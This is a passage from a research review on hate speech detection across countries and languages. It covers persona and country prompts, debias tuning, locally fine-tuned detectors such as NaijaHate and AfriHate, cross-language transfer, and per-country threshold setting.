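Macro F1 fell for all five models when they were given a persona. DeepSeek and Phi 4 missed fewer hateful posts with a persona, but DeepSeek also had the largest fall in macro F1, so it must have flagged many more harmless posts. A persona made some models more lenient and others stricter. An auditor who looked only at misses would have thought that it helped DeepSeek.

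For Llama, the model with the largest rise in misses, Piot and colleagues break the results down by country. The miss rate ranged from 62% for the Ugandan and Nigerian personas to 92% for the North Korean one. They also ran posts by Australian, British and American authors with a persona from the author's own country, and Llama missed 70%, 54% and 60% of the hateful ones. Every persona in the table is above the 32% that Llama missed with no country. (The paper's text puts the British and American rates at about 80% of that baseline, but its table has them about 70% and 85% above it.)

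Some of these rates are less comparable than they look. The researchers discarded answers that were neither True nor False, and the table's counts imply that fewer than half of the hateful posts got a usable answer under the North Korean persona. The British rate comes from only 50 hateful posts, which may have been harder than average. The American result is more reliable. Without a persona, Llama missed 426 hateful posts in total, and the table implies that Americans wrote about 927 hateful posts. Its miss rate on American posts without a persona was therefore at most about 46%, so the persona must have raised it.

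Nemo's miss rates were similar across countries except Australia, where the rate was 47%. Piot and colleagues suggest that the model had learned of Australian prejudice against refugees and applied it to the persona. The high rate may also come from the choice of posts, because Australian posts made up a small part of the test and the other twelve personas judged a different and much larger set.

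### Debias tuning

Piot and colleagues then tried to train the effect away with a method called debias tuning. The model classifies each training post twice, with and without the country. For each answer, the training procedure calculates the usual classification loss, which is larger the less probability the model gives to the correct label. It averages the two losses and increases the average if naming the country seems to have spoiled the answer:

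loss = (1 + α) × (loss without country + loss with country) / 2

The penalty α is above zero when the model answers correctly without the country but incorrectly with it, or when either answer is neither True nor False. Otherwise it is zero, including when both answers are wrong or only the answer with the country is right. If a post's two losses are 0.2 and 1.8, their average is 1.0, and an α of 0.5 would raise the total to 1.5, so the post would change the model more.

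They tuned Llama, Nemo and Phi 4 on 19,306 posts, using personas from only four of the countries: Afghanistan, Brunei, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. One version used the posts in English, and a multilingual version used translations into Persian, Malay and Arabic. The table gives macro F1 on the English test posts.

| Model and prompt | Before tuning | English tuning | Multilingual tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
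| Llama, no country | 0.743 | 0.766 | 0.777 |
| Llama, persona | 0.627 | 0.717 | 0.732 |
| Nemo, no country | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.791 |
| Nemo, persona | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.726 |

Tuning clearly narrowed the gap between the two prompts only for Llama, which had the largest gap at first. It fell from 11.6 points to 4.9 with English tuning and 4.4 with multilingual tuning. Nemo's gap widened slightly, from 5.5 points to 6.3 and 6.4, and its scores with a persona were no better than before. Phi 4 hardly changed, scoring about 0.60 with a persona and 0.66 without.

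The improvement from tuning carried over to some countries left out of it. Llama's miss rate for the Nigerian and Ugandan personas fell from 62% to about 25%, lower than the 33% and 32% it reached for Afghanistan and Brunei, which were in the training data. The Cuban, Nicaraguan and Russian personas still missed more than 60% of hateful posts. Piot and colleagues attribute the Cuban and Nicaraguan results to the lack of Spanish in training, but those personas also did badly on the original English posts, so language can't be the whole reason.

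The paper lists six of the twelve countries as no longer significantly different from Britain after tuning. But three of those six (Afghanistan, Brunei and Saudi Arabia) have p-values just under the paper's cut-off of 0.01, so they should count as different. The British comparison group is also very small.

It is unclear how much of Llama's improvement came from the penalty. The tuning used the correct labels, so it also trained Llama to match MetaHate's labels. Llama's score also rose when the prompt named no country. A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same posts would have separated the two effects.

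The labels are another weakness. When the researchers read a sample of the posts that the tuned models still missed, they doubted 74% of the original labels. One post labelled hateful was "I hate racist people very much." If many of the misses caused by adding a persona were also mislabelled posts, some of the new verdicts were more accurate than the labels.

### The assumption of one correct label

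Debias tuning assumes that a post has the same correct label in every country, so it counts any right answer that the persona turns wrong as bias. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) similarly assumes that the correct label doesn't depend on the annotator's gender. It treats a model as biased if its label changes when the prompt describes the annotator as male instead of female.

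There is direct evidence against assuming that one label is right for every country. Annotators in the five CREHate countries agreed on only 56.2% of posts. If a post is labelled hateful but Saudi annotators would not call it hateful, debias tuning would train a model playing a Saudi person to give the wrong answer for that person.

However, Llama's changed verdicts don't seem to reflect knowledge of local opinion. Countries disagree in both directions, each finding some posts more hateful than another country does and others less, whereas Llama became more lenient under every persona, including the American one. The role-play instruction itself could have caused much of this, but the study didn't test that with a persona that had no country, such as "someone who likes gardening". *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) included a similar test, in which irrelevant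 details in the prompt changed the models' labels substantially, sometimes more than demographic details did, although the demographic changes were more systematic.

The wording of the prompt probably also matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ways of writing a persona prompt and notes that small changes in wording can change results. Piot and colleagues used only one wording, which tells the model to adhere strictly to an identity. An assistant's memory would contain something closer to "lives in Saudi Arabia", which could affect hate speech verdicts much less.

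Leaving the country out does not make a model neutral either. *LUCid* (2026) asked models location-dependent questions without naming a location, and most replies assumed the United States or another Western country. A model that ignores the country named in a prompt may therefore still apply one country's standard to every country.

### Naming where the post was written

A prompt can also say which country a post comes from without giving the model a persona. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) put the words "The following statement was made in" and a country name before each CREHate post, then asked whether the statement was hateful. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the model's answers agreed with the labels from each country's own annotators.

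Naming the country raised the agreement of FlanT5-XXL, an open Google model with 11 billion parameters, for all five countries, and most for South Africa. GPT-3.5, tested on 500 posts, still agreed more with American, British and Australian annotators than with South African and Singaporean ones. FlanT5 had more room to improve, because its agreement with CREHate's majority labels without a country was 0.30, compared with 0.52 for GPT-3.5. In the CREHate paper's own test, by contrast, naming the country slightly lowered GPT-4's agreement with Singaporean and American labels.

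Naming the language of the post in the prompt helped GPT-3.5 more consistently. Agreement with the existing labels rose from 0.58 to 0.66 for Arabic, 0.34 to 0.43 for French, 0.50 to 0.54 for German and 0.24 to 0.37 for Hindi. With the whole prompt in Hindi, agreement was close to chance either way (0.02 and 0.03). Each dataset has only one set of labels, so the gains show better accuracy on those posts, but not necessarily a closer match to opinion in any country.

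The study also shows how easily a sentence placed before a post can change a model's label. FlanT5 labelled 56% of posts hateful when it got no extra information. The share rose to 81% when the prompt included an invented claim that 100% of annotators had found the post hateful, and fell to 45% when the invented claim was that none had. A change in this share after the prompt names a country is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about that country.

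Masud and colleagues recommend adding the country or language to the prompt, since platforms already have this information. Both models they tested are now old, so a platform should check that doing this still helps with the model it uses.

### Newer models

The best recent test of how to phrase a country prompt used questions about social values rather than hate speech. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 13 combinations of language and country. They either told the model that the user was from the country, asked it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

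They then measured how far the model's answer was from the real survey responses, on a scale from 0 to 100 points. Before the prompt named a country, the average distance was between 31 and 37 points. The table shows how many points closer each prompt brought the model.

| Model | User is from the country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
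| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, and for Claude the phrasing made almost no difference. Gemini's result is less certain because it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts. Stating where the user lived helped least for every model, but it still changed the answers. GPT-5.4's answers moved by an average of 16.6 points on the same scale and ended up only 0.7 points closer to the country's views. If the same holds for hate speech, a remembered location would change verdicts without bringing them much closer to local views, and a moderator who wants a local verdict would do better to ask the model to predict one.

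Personas have done little better at reproducing how real groups rate offensive text. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models on three rating tasks, including the offensiveness of Reddit comments. They compared the spread of ratings a model predicted for a group with the spread of ratings real annotators from that group gave. Describing the annotator moved the models' predictions closer to majority groups' ratings and further from minority groups', most strongly for offensiveness.

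In one example, four women rated a comment about abortion laws. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When told to judge as a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", leaving 16% for all other ratings, although half the women had chosen one of them. The study varied gender, age, race and education, but not country.

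Other results are mixed. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), country personas moved Qwen and OLMo closer to people's answers about social situations but moved GPT, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek further away. Averaged over the models, Indian and American personas improved the match slightly, while British and South African ones tended to worsen it. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* found that personas improved hate speech classification, but the simulated groups still did not match the real ones.

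Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, offer a partial explanation. They gave three small models each annotator's background and asked them to predict that person's verdicts on posts from two datasets. The background made the models rank posts less accurately in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. It helped when the researchers trained a classifier to use it mainly on posts where the text alone left the verdict uncertain. Naming the country may likewise help on borderline posts and distract on clear ones.

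### When a verdict should change with the country

A prompt should distinguish the country where someone wrote a post from the country whose standard applies, which determines the rule to enforce. The same word can mean different things in different places, as "aboki" does in northern and southern Nigeria, so a moderator who enforces one policy everywhere still needs to know where a post came from.

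When a single written policy applies, a model should give the same verdict whichever country the reader is in, and Piot and colleagues are right to count a change as an error. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, for example, judged posts from every country by Twitter's rules. A single verdict is also safer when an assistant's user has not asked for a local view. For a Saudi user, Llama classified a post about hating songs sung by girls as not hate speech. Even if most Saudis agreed, a Saudi woman who asked might want to know whether the post attacks women rather than whether most people around her would tolerate it.

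A verdict should depend on the country when laws differ or when the question is about local opinion. Models have handled both cases badly. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), models given the text of the law often failed to apply it when judging whether a post was prosecutable, and relied on what they had learned in pretraining. *Mind the Gesture* (2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B on gestures that are offensive in some countries and harmless in others. Both called too many gestures offensive even when the prompt named the country. Newer models may do better on either task, but a platform should not assume they do.

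Explaining the local background may work better than naming the country, because a model told only "South Korea" has to guess what a cultural reference means. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), three GPT-4o moderators averaged 67% accuracy on 12 Korean comments, and 92% once they had notes on the cultural references. Three people who weren't Korean went from 22% to 61%. However, the 12 comments were hand-picked and too few to measure the gain reliably, and the people saw the same comments twice.

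Most posts probably don't need to be judged by people from the country concerned. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, analysed eight datasets of safety ratings, including CREHate, and estimated that about 10% of items would be wrongly rated safe if some cultural groups were missing from the raters. Language models could not reliably replace the missing raters. Fine-tuned models could identify items on which raters from different cultures disagreed, so a platform could use one to find those posts and send them to people from the country concerned.

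A platform could use the same model for both aims by putting its policy in one prompt and asking for a prediction of local opinion in another. Debias tuning works against this, because it trains the model to give the same label whatever country the prompt names. An assistant's developer could change how stored facts are organised instead of retraining the model. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* reports that organising stored facts, rather than listing them, reduced their use in unrelated conversations across seven models, without deleting any. Nobody seems to have tried this on hate speech.

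An auditor can check whether a country prompt works as intended by counting how many verdicts move towards the labels of that country's annotators and how many move away. Naming Singapore changed roughly 7% of GPT-4's verdicts on CREHate and lowered its agreement with Singaporeans by 1.4 points. With two possible labels, every changed verdict either gains or loses a match, so about 2.8% of verdicts moved towards the Singaporean label and 4.2% moved away. Repeating the count with an irrelevant persona would show how many of those changes had to do with Singapore.

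## Training a detector for one population

New posts from a country can teach a model slurs that it has never seen. Naming the country in a prompt can't do this, and neither can deleting or rebalancing suspicious words in the training data. In population-specific fine-tuning, a team collects posts from the people the detector will serve, recruits annotators to label them, and trains an existing language model further on the labelled posts. Some teams first continue the model's pretraining on unlabelled local text. After fine-tuning, the team should test the detector on random local posts and check whether it has become worse at anything else.

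*NaijaHate*, the 2024 study of Nigerian Twitter, is the best guide to these steps because it compares several of the choices. Its main scores are average precision on 30,000 random Nigerian tweets, 49 of which were hateful. Each hateful tweet counts for about two points of the score, so small differences between detectors mean little.

### Collecting local posts

NaijaHate collected the tweets of users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria, then those of any other Nigerian users mentioned in them, and repeated this until no new users turned up. This produced 2.2 billion tweets by 2.8 million users, written between 2007 and 2023. NaijaHate then drew one random sample of 100 million for training and a separate one for testing.

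A team that collects posts by location gets whatever languages people there use on the platform. On Nigerian Twitter, 77% of the tweets were in English, 7% in Nigerian Pidgin, and about 1% each in Hausa and Yoruba, so a detector trained on them is mostly a detector for Nigerian English.

Collecting posts by language is harder. When Muhammad and colleagues built AfriHate, Twitter's data service supported only two of the dataset's 15 languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, so they searched by keyword, hashtag, location and account name. Native speakers gathered the Kinyarwanda and Twi tweets by hand. Existing tools for identifying languages often failed on African social media posts, partly because people mix languages, so the team trained its own.

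Both projects relied on research access that Twitter has since withdrawn. *IndRegBias* instead took its 25,000 comments from Reddit forums and YouTube channels that discuss regional stereotypes in India, so the comments are weak evidence of how Indians write on other subjects.

### Recruiting and training annotators

The NaijaHate team hired two women and two men, one from each of Nigeria's four largest ethnic groups (Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani), at $12 an hour. Three of the four labelled each tweet, following long written guidelines. All three agreed on 90% of the tweets, but most of the tweets were plainly harmless and so easy to agree on. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.7.

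Choosing annotators from different ethnic groups makes sense in a country where much of the hate speech is between those groups. But each tweet got only three labels, so one group was always missing. If the team assigned tweets at random, about a quarter of the attacks on Fulani people had no Fulani annotator. A fourth label on every tweet would have fixed this and raised the cost of labeling by a third.

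The usual crowdsourcing sites lack annotators for African languages, so Muhammad and colleagues trained three to eleven native speakers per language and put another in charge of quality. Agreement between annotators, measured by a version of kappa, ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu.

In eight languages, including Kinyarwanda and Zulu, annotators first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive, because a pilot had found too few of them. This saved labelling time and probably raised agreement between annotators, but it favoured obvious abuse, so a detector trained on these tweets has fewer examples of the ambiguous posts that cause errors later.

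### Continuing the pretraining on local text

A language model gains its general knowledge by predicting missing words in a very large amount of text. A team can continue this process on unlabelled local posts to teach the model local spelling and vocabulary before the labelled training begins. This extra step needs computing time but no annotators.

NaijaHate measured the gain by comparing two versions of the multilingual model XLM-R. One was XLM-T, an existing version further pretrained on 198 million tweets in many languages. The other was further pretrained on 198 million Nigerian tweets. After the same fine-tuning, XLM-T scored 22.5% on the random sample and the Nigerian version scored 33.1%. Each score has a published margin of error of about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Using all 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets, 11 times as many, raised the score only to 33.7%.

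Local pretraining may not be necessary, though. BERTweet, a model pretrained on English tweets, scored 34.0% after the same fine-tuning. The team suggests that it benefited from the amount of English on Nigerian Twitter and perhaps from Nigerian tweets in its pretraining data. An English model would presumably fail for people who write mainly in Hausa.

The kind of text used for extra pretraining also matters. A version of XLM-R with extra pretraining on news in Nigerian Pidgin scored 19.1%, no better than XLM-T, probably because news differs so much from tweets. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) instead uses social media posts in African languages for the extra pretraining.

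### Choosing the posts to label

The NaijaHate training set had 4,012 labelled tweets. The team found 1,607 of them by searching for words associated with hate and for the names of groups that Nigerians often attack. The team found the rest by certainty sampling, in 25 rounds of 100 tweets, all from the tenth of tweets that a classifier scored highest.

The two methods found different kinds of hate speech. Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets in the keyword sample contained none of the search words, compared with 72.5% in the certainty sample and 93.8% in the random sample. Almost all the hateful tweets in the keyword sample were therefore of a type that is rare on Nigerian Twitter.

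To test whether more varied training data helped, the team cut both samples to the same size and the same share of hateful tweets. Classifiers trained on the varied sample did better on random tweets, and the gain was especially large for BERTweet. Among classifiers trained only on the keyword tweets, the one pretrained on Nigerian text beat BERTweet. Pretraining on local text may therefore partly make up for narrow labelled data.

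Muhammad and colleagues call certainty sampling "not ideal" for under-resourced African languages, and they relabelled the hateful and offensive NaijaHate tweets before adding them to their Pidgin data. Their caution is reasonable because a classifier tends to find posts like those it already recognises. But the comparison at equal size is direct evidence that certainty sampling works better than a keyword list.

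Training data from the right country is not enough by itself. NaijaHate also trained XLM-T on two older Nigerian datasets, one about hatred of Fulani herdsmen and one of tweets from the EndSARS protests against police violence and the 2023 election. These classifiers scored 3.3% and 1.9% on the random tweets, below Perspective's 4.3%. XLM-T scored 22.5% when trained on NaijaHate's own tweets.

Some of that advantage comes from the same annotators labelling the training and test tweets under the same guidelines, whereas the older datasets defined hate speech differently. The Nigerian classifier's drop in performance between HateDay and the 2026 audit suggests that labelling rules may matter a great deal.

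### Fine-tuning a larger language model

Teams can also fine-tune a general language model with billions of parameters. To save computation, they usually freeze the model's weights and train a small set of added ones. *IndRegBias* fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 this way and tested it on comments left out of training.

Fine-tuning raised the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter version from 0.77 to 0.90 and that of the 32-billion-parameter version from 0.72 to 0.90. In a preliminary test, putting 50 labelled examples in the prompt, with no training, raised the smaller model's F1 to 0.82, so a team with little money could start there. Labelling every comment as biased would give an F1 of about 0.68, because 52% of the comments were biased.

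The label, however, is regional bias, not hate speech. It covers any stereotype about an Indian region, including compliments such as "Himachalis are so sweet", about people from a northern state. A platform that removed everything this detector flagged would therefore remove praise. The platform could use only the comments that annotators rated moderate or severe, about 71% of the biased ones, but severity is harder to learn. Fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's F1 on severe comments from 0.45 to only 0.53.

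The test comments came from the same forums and videos as the training comments. A detector would probably do worse on ordinary Indian posts, where regional insults are much rarer.

### Testing on random local posts

NaijaHate tested its detectors on three sets of tweets. The first was a held-out tenth of the labelled training tweets. The second combined the 200 tweets from the test pool that each of ten trained classifiers scored highest. Half of the tweets in this set were hateful. The third was the random sample. The table gives average precision in percent.

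| Detector | Held-back tweets | Highest-scored tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | not tested | 60.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5, instructions only | not tested | 60.3 | 3.1 |
| XLM-T, trained on American data | not tested | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| XLM-T, trained on NaijaHate | 79.0 | 84.5 | 22.5 |
| BERTweet, trained on NaijaHate | 83.6 | 88.5 | 34.0 |
| Nigerian-pretrained model, trained on NaijaHate | 83.4 | 89.3 | 33.7 |

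The problem is further from solved than the first column alone suggests. Much of the fall to the last column is due to prevalence, because about 28% of the held-back tweets were hateful, compared with only 0.16% of the random ones. A score of 34% is still about 200 times the score expected by chance.

The easier tests also hide differences between detectors. On the highest-scored tweets, Perspective's score was two-thirds of the Nigerian model's, but on random tweets it was about an eighth. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so its row shows only what a cheap language model could do in early 2024.

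Even the best local detector could not reach both 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold, and its highest F1 was about 0.40. Muhammad and colleagues say that models trained on AfriHate should not remove posts automatically and that native or near-native speakers should stay involved.

### Checking what the detector has lost

Training on one population's posts can make a detector worse for others. The XLM-T classifier trained on American data had an average precision of 84.2% on held-back posts from its own dataset and 0.6% on random Nigerian tweets. For example, it wrongly flagged a Hausa greeting that means "How are you" because the greeting contains a word spelled like an American slur for Jews. A classifier trained only on Nigerian tweets could learn to ignore the slur.

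A local detector can also miss hate speech that its own population writes in more standard English. *LionGuard* (2024), a classifier for Singapore, caught a comment addressed to "you CECA dogs", which OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective and Llama Guard all missed. CECA is a trade agreement between India and Singapore, and some Singaporeans use the name as an insult for Indian immigrants. But LionGuard missed a comment that called Malaysians living in Singapore "leeches", which OpenAI's service and Llama Guard caught. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often the detectors' errors differ.

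Fine-tuning can even lower performance in the language it targets. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) tested open language models on hate speech in Southeast Asian languages before and after fine-tuning on local social media posts. Precision rose for every model, but performance fell in Malay, Thai and Indonesian. The fine-tuned models probably flagged fewer posts and missed more hateful ones. A mismatch between the training and test material may have contributed, since the Indonesian training posts came from a 2019 Twitter dataset, while the tests are written to check specific abilities.

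A team should therefore keep the old detector and run it and the new one on the same tests: random local posts, posts from other populations that the platform serves, and local posts in standard English. If each detector catches hate speech that the other misses, the platform can send a post to reviewers when either flags it. This misses less hate speech, but reviewers have to read both detectors' false positives.

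### What transfers between varieties and languages

A detector trained on labelled posts from one country may work poorly in another, even if the two share a language. The NaijaHate paper cites a study of varieties of Spanish by Castillo-López and colleagues (2023) as evidence that patterns of hate speech learned in one dialect carry over poorly to another. Words with different regional meanings, such as "fregar", are an obvious cause.

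Much text has no regional marking, though. In *Common Ground, Diverse Roots* (Lopetegui, Riabi and Seddah, 2024), three native speakers of Cuban Spanish read 1,762 tweets and could not tell whether 46% of them were Cuban. In a set of newspaper sentences from Spain and Argentina, 38% fitted both varieties or neither. Detectors trained elsewhere should work better on such text, and local training data matters most for the rest.

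Some of that nearly half of hate speech may still need local knowledge, because a post in standard Spanish can refer to a local event or politician. The share may also differ at other times, since the tweets came from two days of protest in Cuba in July 2021, when people elsewhere were probably tweeting about Cuba too. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish*, Pérez, Miguel and Cotik studied the variety spoken around Buenos Aires and Montevideo and also stressed the importance of working with text from the variety concerned.

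*When Does Hate Transfer?* measures transfer between languages on a larger scale. It fine-tunes Llama 3 separately on hate speech data in each of 14 languages, then tests each version on all 14. The model trained on Urdu had a macro F1 of 85 on Hindi, as good as the one trained on Hindi. The model trained on English had 78 on French and 69 on German, compared with 94 and 90 for the models trained on those languages. The model trained on Chinese had only 38 on Arabic.

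The researchers also read examples and found that models could recognise open abuse even in distant languages. A model trained on Persian, for instance, recognised a French death wish that contained a racial insult. Models mostly failed to recognise sarcasm and allusion across languages. The model trained on Spanish caught crude insults to Chinese feminists but missed a misogynistic remark that blamed an emperor's ruined reputation on his consort's family. A model trained on Korean did better on such posts. These informal readings suggest that training data from other languages will be least useful for posts that depend heavily on local knowledge.

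### One detector per country or one for all

A separate detector for each population fits local usage best but needs enough hateful posts from each. A shared detector can use data from other populations to learn about rare kinds of abuse, but it may fit the largest datasets at the expense of the smallest. *When Does Hate Transfer?* compares four ways of training the same model. The table gives macro F1 for seven of the languages and the average for all 14.

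| Test language | Own language only | All 14 languages | All 14 in equal amounts | Group of related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| Korean | 75 | 71 | 73 | 75 |
| Average of 14 | 85.0 | 81.6 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

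Pooling the training data from all the languages improved detection in the European languages but made it much worse in Persian, Bengali, Malay and Hindi. Using equal amounts of data from each language recovered only part of the loss. Training on a group of languages between which transfer had worked well, such as Urdu, Hindi and Bengali, always matched or beat training on a language's own data. The average gain was 2.9 points (the paper's text gives 5.6, which its table doesn't support). Two versions of Google's Gemma gained 2.4 and 2.1 points.

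The evidence for training on groups of languages is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers chose the groups after seeing which languages did well on the same test sets, which biases the comparison in the groups' favour. Training on a group also used more posts than training on one language, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. Roughly half the test posts were hateful, far more than in a real feed.

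Pooling gave better results in AfriHate, perhaps because one team built all its datasets under one scheme. Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned AfroXLMR-76L, a model pretrained on African languages, on each language separately and on all 15 together. Pooling raised the average macro F1 from 76.5 to 78.2, and the pooled model did best in 11 languages. The next table shows the F1 for hateful tweets alone. The last column shows GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with 20 examples in its prompt.

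| Language | Hateful tweets in dataset | Trained on own language | Trained on all 15 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 147 | 69 | 80 | 68 |
| Yoruba | 150 | 7 | 12 | 53 |
| Xhosa | 210 | 66 | 72 | 38 |
| Hausa | 343 | 80 | 73 | 41 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 1,177 | 53 | 49 | 57 |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 83 | 85 | 64 |

Pooling languages helped most where hateful tweets were scarcest, but the Hausa and Pidgin detectors did better when trained on their own language alone. The Yoruba detectors failed with either approach, and GPT-4o did far better. These figures come from single training runs, and 147 Zulu tweets split between training and testing are too few to support fine distinctions. Still, the number of hateful examples seems a better guide than the country to which approach to try. A team with a couple of hundred hateful examples should try pooling them with data from related languages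 and prompting a strong model, while a team with thousands can try its own detector first.

Another design keeps one model but gives it information about the reader. Cai and Zafarani tested one such method, hate subspace modelling, on the CREHate annotations. It lists every combination of an annotator's traits, such as American, Christian, and American and Christian together. Because few annotators have the same full background, it pools the labels from everyone who shares a combination and uses them to derive a short list of numbers for that combination. A weighted sum of the lists for an annotator's combinations is that person's "hate subspace", which a classifier uses along with the text to predict how that person would label it.

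The gain over the best ordinary classifier averaged 1.05 points across four measures. It may be smaller in practice, because one input comes from how people labelled the post being classified, and a new post has no labels. Without that input, accuracy was 76.8%, less than half a point above the best ordinary classifier.

It is also unclear whether the model learned anything about culture. Cai and Zafarani gave it the phrase "These disgusting" followed by "female" or "male". If it had learned that groups are more sensitive to attacks on themselves, it should have predicted higher scores for men than for women when the target was male. It predicted higher scores for women for both phrases. Women may simply be stricter judges, as Cai and Zafarani say, so the test is inconclusive. For now, the method is a weak alternative to collecting local posts.

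### Groups that a national detector can miss

A country is often too large to treat as one population. NaijaHate's random sample would contain about 300 tweets in Hausa, and at the overall prevalence fewer than one of them would be hateful. The 34% score therefore does not measure how well the detector works for people who tweet in Hausa. In *IndRegBias*, 40% of the biased comments target South Indians, about 5% target people from the Northeast and 2% target people from central India. A model could reach an F1 of 0.90 on this mixture and still do badly on insults to people from the Northeast.

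Teams can report scores for each group and collect more test posts for groups that have too few. Separate detectors for every region would multiply the costs and would not resolve cases such as "aboki", where people from both parts of Nigeria use the same platform. In such cases, the detector needs the conversation or the writer's region as well as the post.

The people who supply the posts and labels are not typical either. Six university students from diverse backgrounds labelled the Indian comments in two groups of three. The two groups agreed closely (a kappa of 0.91), but farm workers or older people might still judge some comments differently.

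Finding users by profile location seems to favour well-connected ones. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, the median follower count was 241 in the English-language sample. In the country samples, which include only people with a usable profile location, it was 281 for India, 480 for the United States, 557 for Nigeria and 828 for Kenya. The NaijaHate team's method of following mentions probably also favours well-connected users, since it finds people whom others talk about. Recruiting annotators outside the big cities would help with the labels, but it wouldn't add posts from people missing from the sample.

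### What a small country can afford

NaijaHate needed about 108,000 labels, which would cost roughly $13,000 at $12 an hour and 100 posts an hour, the 2026 audit's assumed reading speed for moderators. The random test sample accounts for about $10,800 of this and the training set for only $1,400. These figures leave out the researchers' salaries, annotator training, computing and access to the posts, which may well cost more than the labelling.

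A government or charity that can't afford all of this should still keep the test on randomly sampled posts, because the other tests make detectors look much better than they are. Sampling posts at known rates, with higher rates for those the detector scores highest, would reduce the number of labels needed. Several teams could also share one test sample and compare their detectors on it.

Training a detector for one population can also take little data and computing. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a newer classifier for Singapore's mixture of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, uses an existing multilingual model to turn each post into a list of numbers and trains only a small classifier on top. It had a higher F1 than commercial and open moderation systems across 17 datasets, some Singaporean and some general English. Singapore is a rich country with many engineers, but a poorer one could copy the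 design if the underlying model handles its languages well.

Prompting a stronger model may eventually remove the need for local fine-tuning. GPT-4o averaged about 62 on AfriHate with instructions alone and about 71 with 20 examples in the prompt, compared with 78 for the fine-tuned model. GPT-5 also trailed small fine-tuned classifiers on CREHate by about five points. Models have improved since both tests, so it makes sense for a team to try the best one available on its local test sample, which it needs either way, before paying for a training set.

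Someone also has to pay to keep the detector up to date. The NaijaHate tweets end in July 2023, so a classifier trained on them has no examples of insults that Nigerians coined later. Labelling a few hundred new posts a year, chosen by certainty sampling, would cost little at NaijaHate's rates, but the team would still need access to current posts.

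## Setting thresholds and assigning reviewers on a platform

A platform often has to run a detector that works better in some countries than in others, because building a better local one takes time and money. Without replacing the detector, it can still set a separate threshold for each country, send posts to reviewers who know the dialect, or assign more reviewers to the places where the detector is weakest.

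### One threshold or many

A single threshold treats languages alike only if a score means the same thing in each of them. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems, including an open toxicity classifier whose typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 in both languages, it flagged 42% of the harmless French sentences and missed 54% of the French implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs or swear words). In Portuguese, it flagged 58% of the harmless sentences and missed 25% of the implicit hate.

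A lower threshold for French and a higher one for Portuguese would bring these error rates closer together, but the classifier would still be poor at detecting hate speech in both languages. Given one sentence of implicit hate and one harmless sentence, it scored the hateful one higher 53% of the time in French and 62% in Portuguese, where guessing would give 50%. The test was deliberately hard because many of the harmless sentences resembled hate speech, such as those quoting it to object to it.

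The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a safety model from Alibaba, scored implicit hate higher than a harmless sentence 84% of the time in English and 59% of the time in Arabic, so no threshold for Arabic would match its error rates in English. Alibaba built it to judge requests to chatbots, so a model made for social media might do better.

Choosing a threshold for a country also requires labelled posts from that country, and having few of them makes the choice less reliable. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 test cases per language, the highest and lowest measured error rates differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 800 cases, they differed by 3.3 points. A platform that adjusted its thresholds after the smaller test would mostly be correcting for chance.

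Platforms generally keep their thresholds secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them sets thresholds by country.

### Equal precision or equal false positive rates

Suppose the detector is good enough everywhere that the operator can pick thresholds giving every country the same precision and the same recall. Harmless posts will still run very different risks. Rearranging the formula for precision gives the false positive rate *f* in terms of prevalence *p*, precision and recall *r*:

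f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × r

p / (1 − p) is the number of hateful posts for every harmless one, and (1 − precision) / precision is the number of wrong flags for every correct one. If precision and recall are the same in two countries, only p / (1 − p) differs between them. HateDay found that 1.7% of posts in India and 0.2% in Kenya were hateful, which makes p / (1 − p) 0.0173 in India and 0.0020 in Kenya. The Indian false positive rate must therefore be about 8.6 times the Kenyan one.

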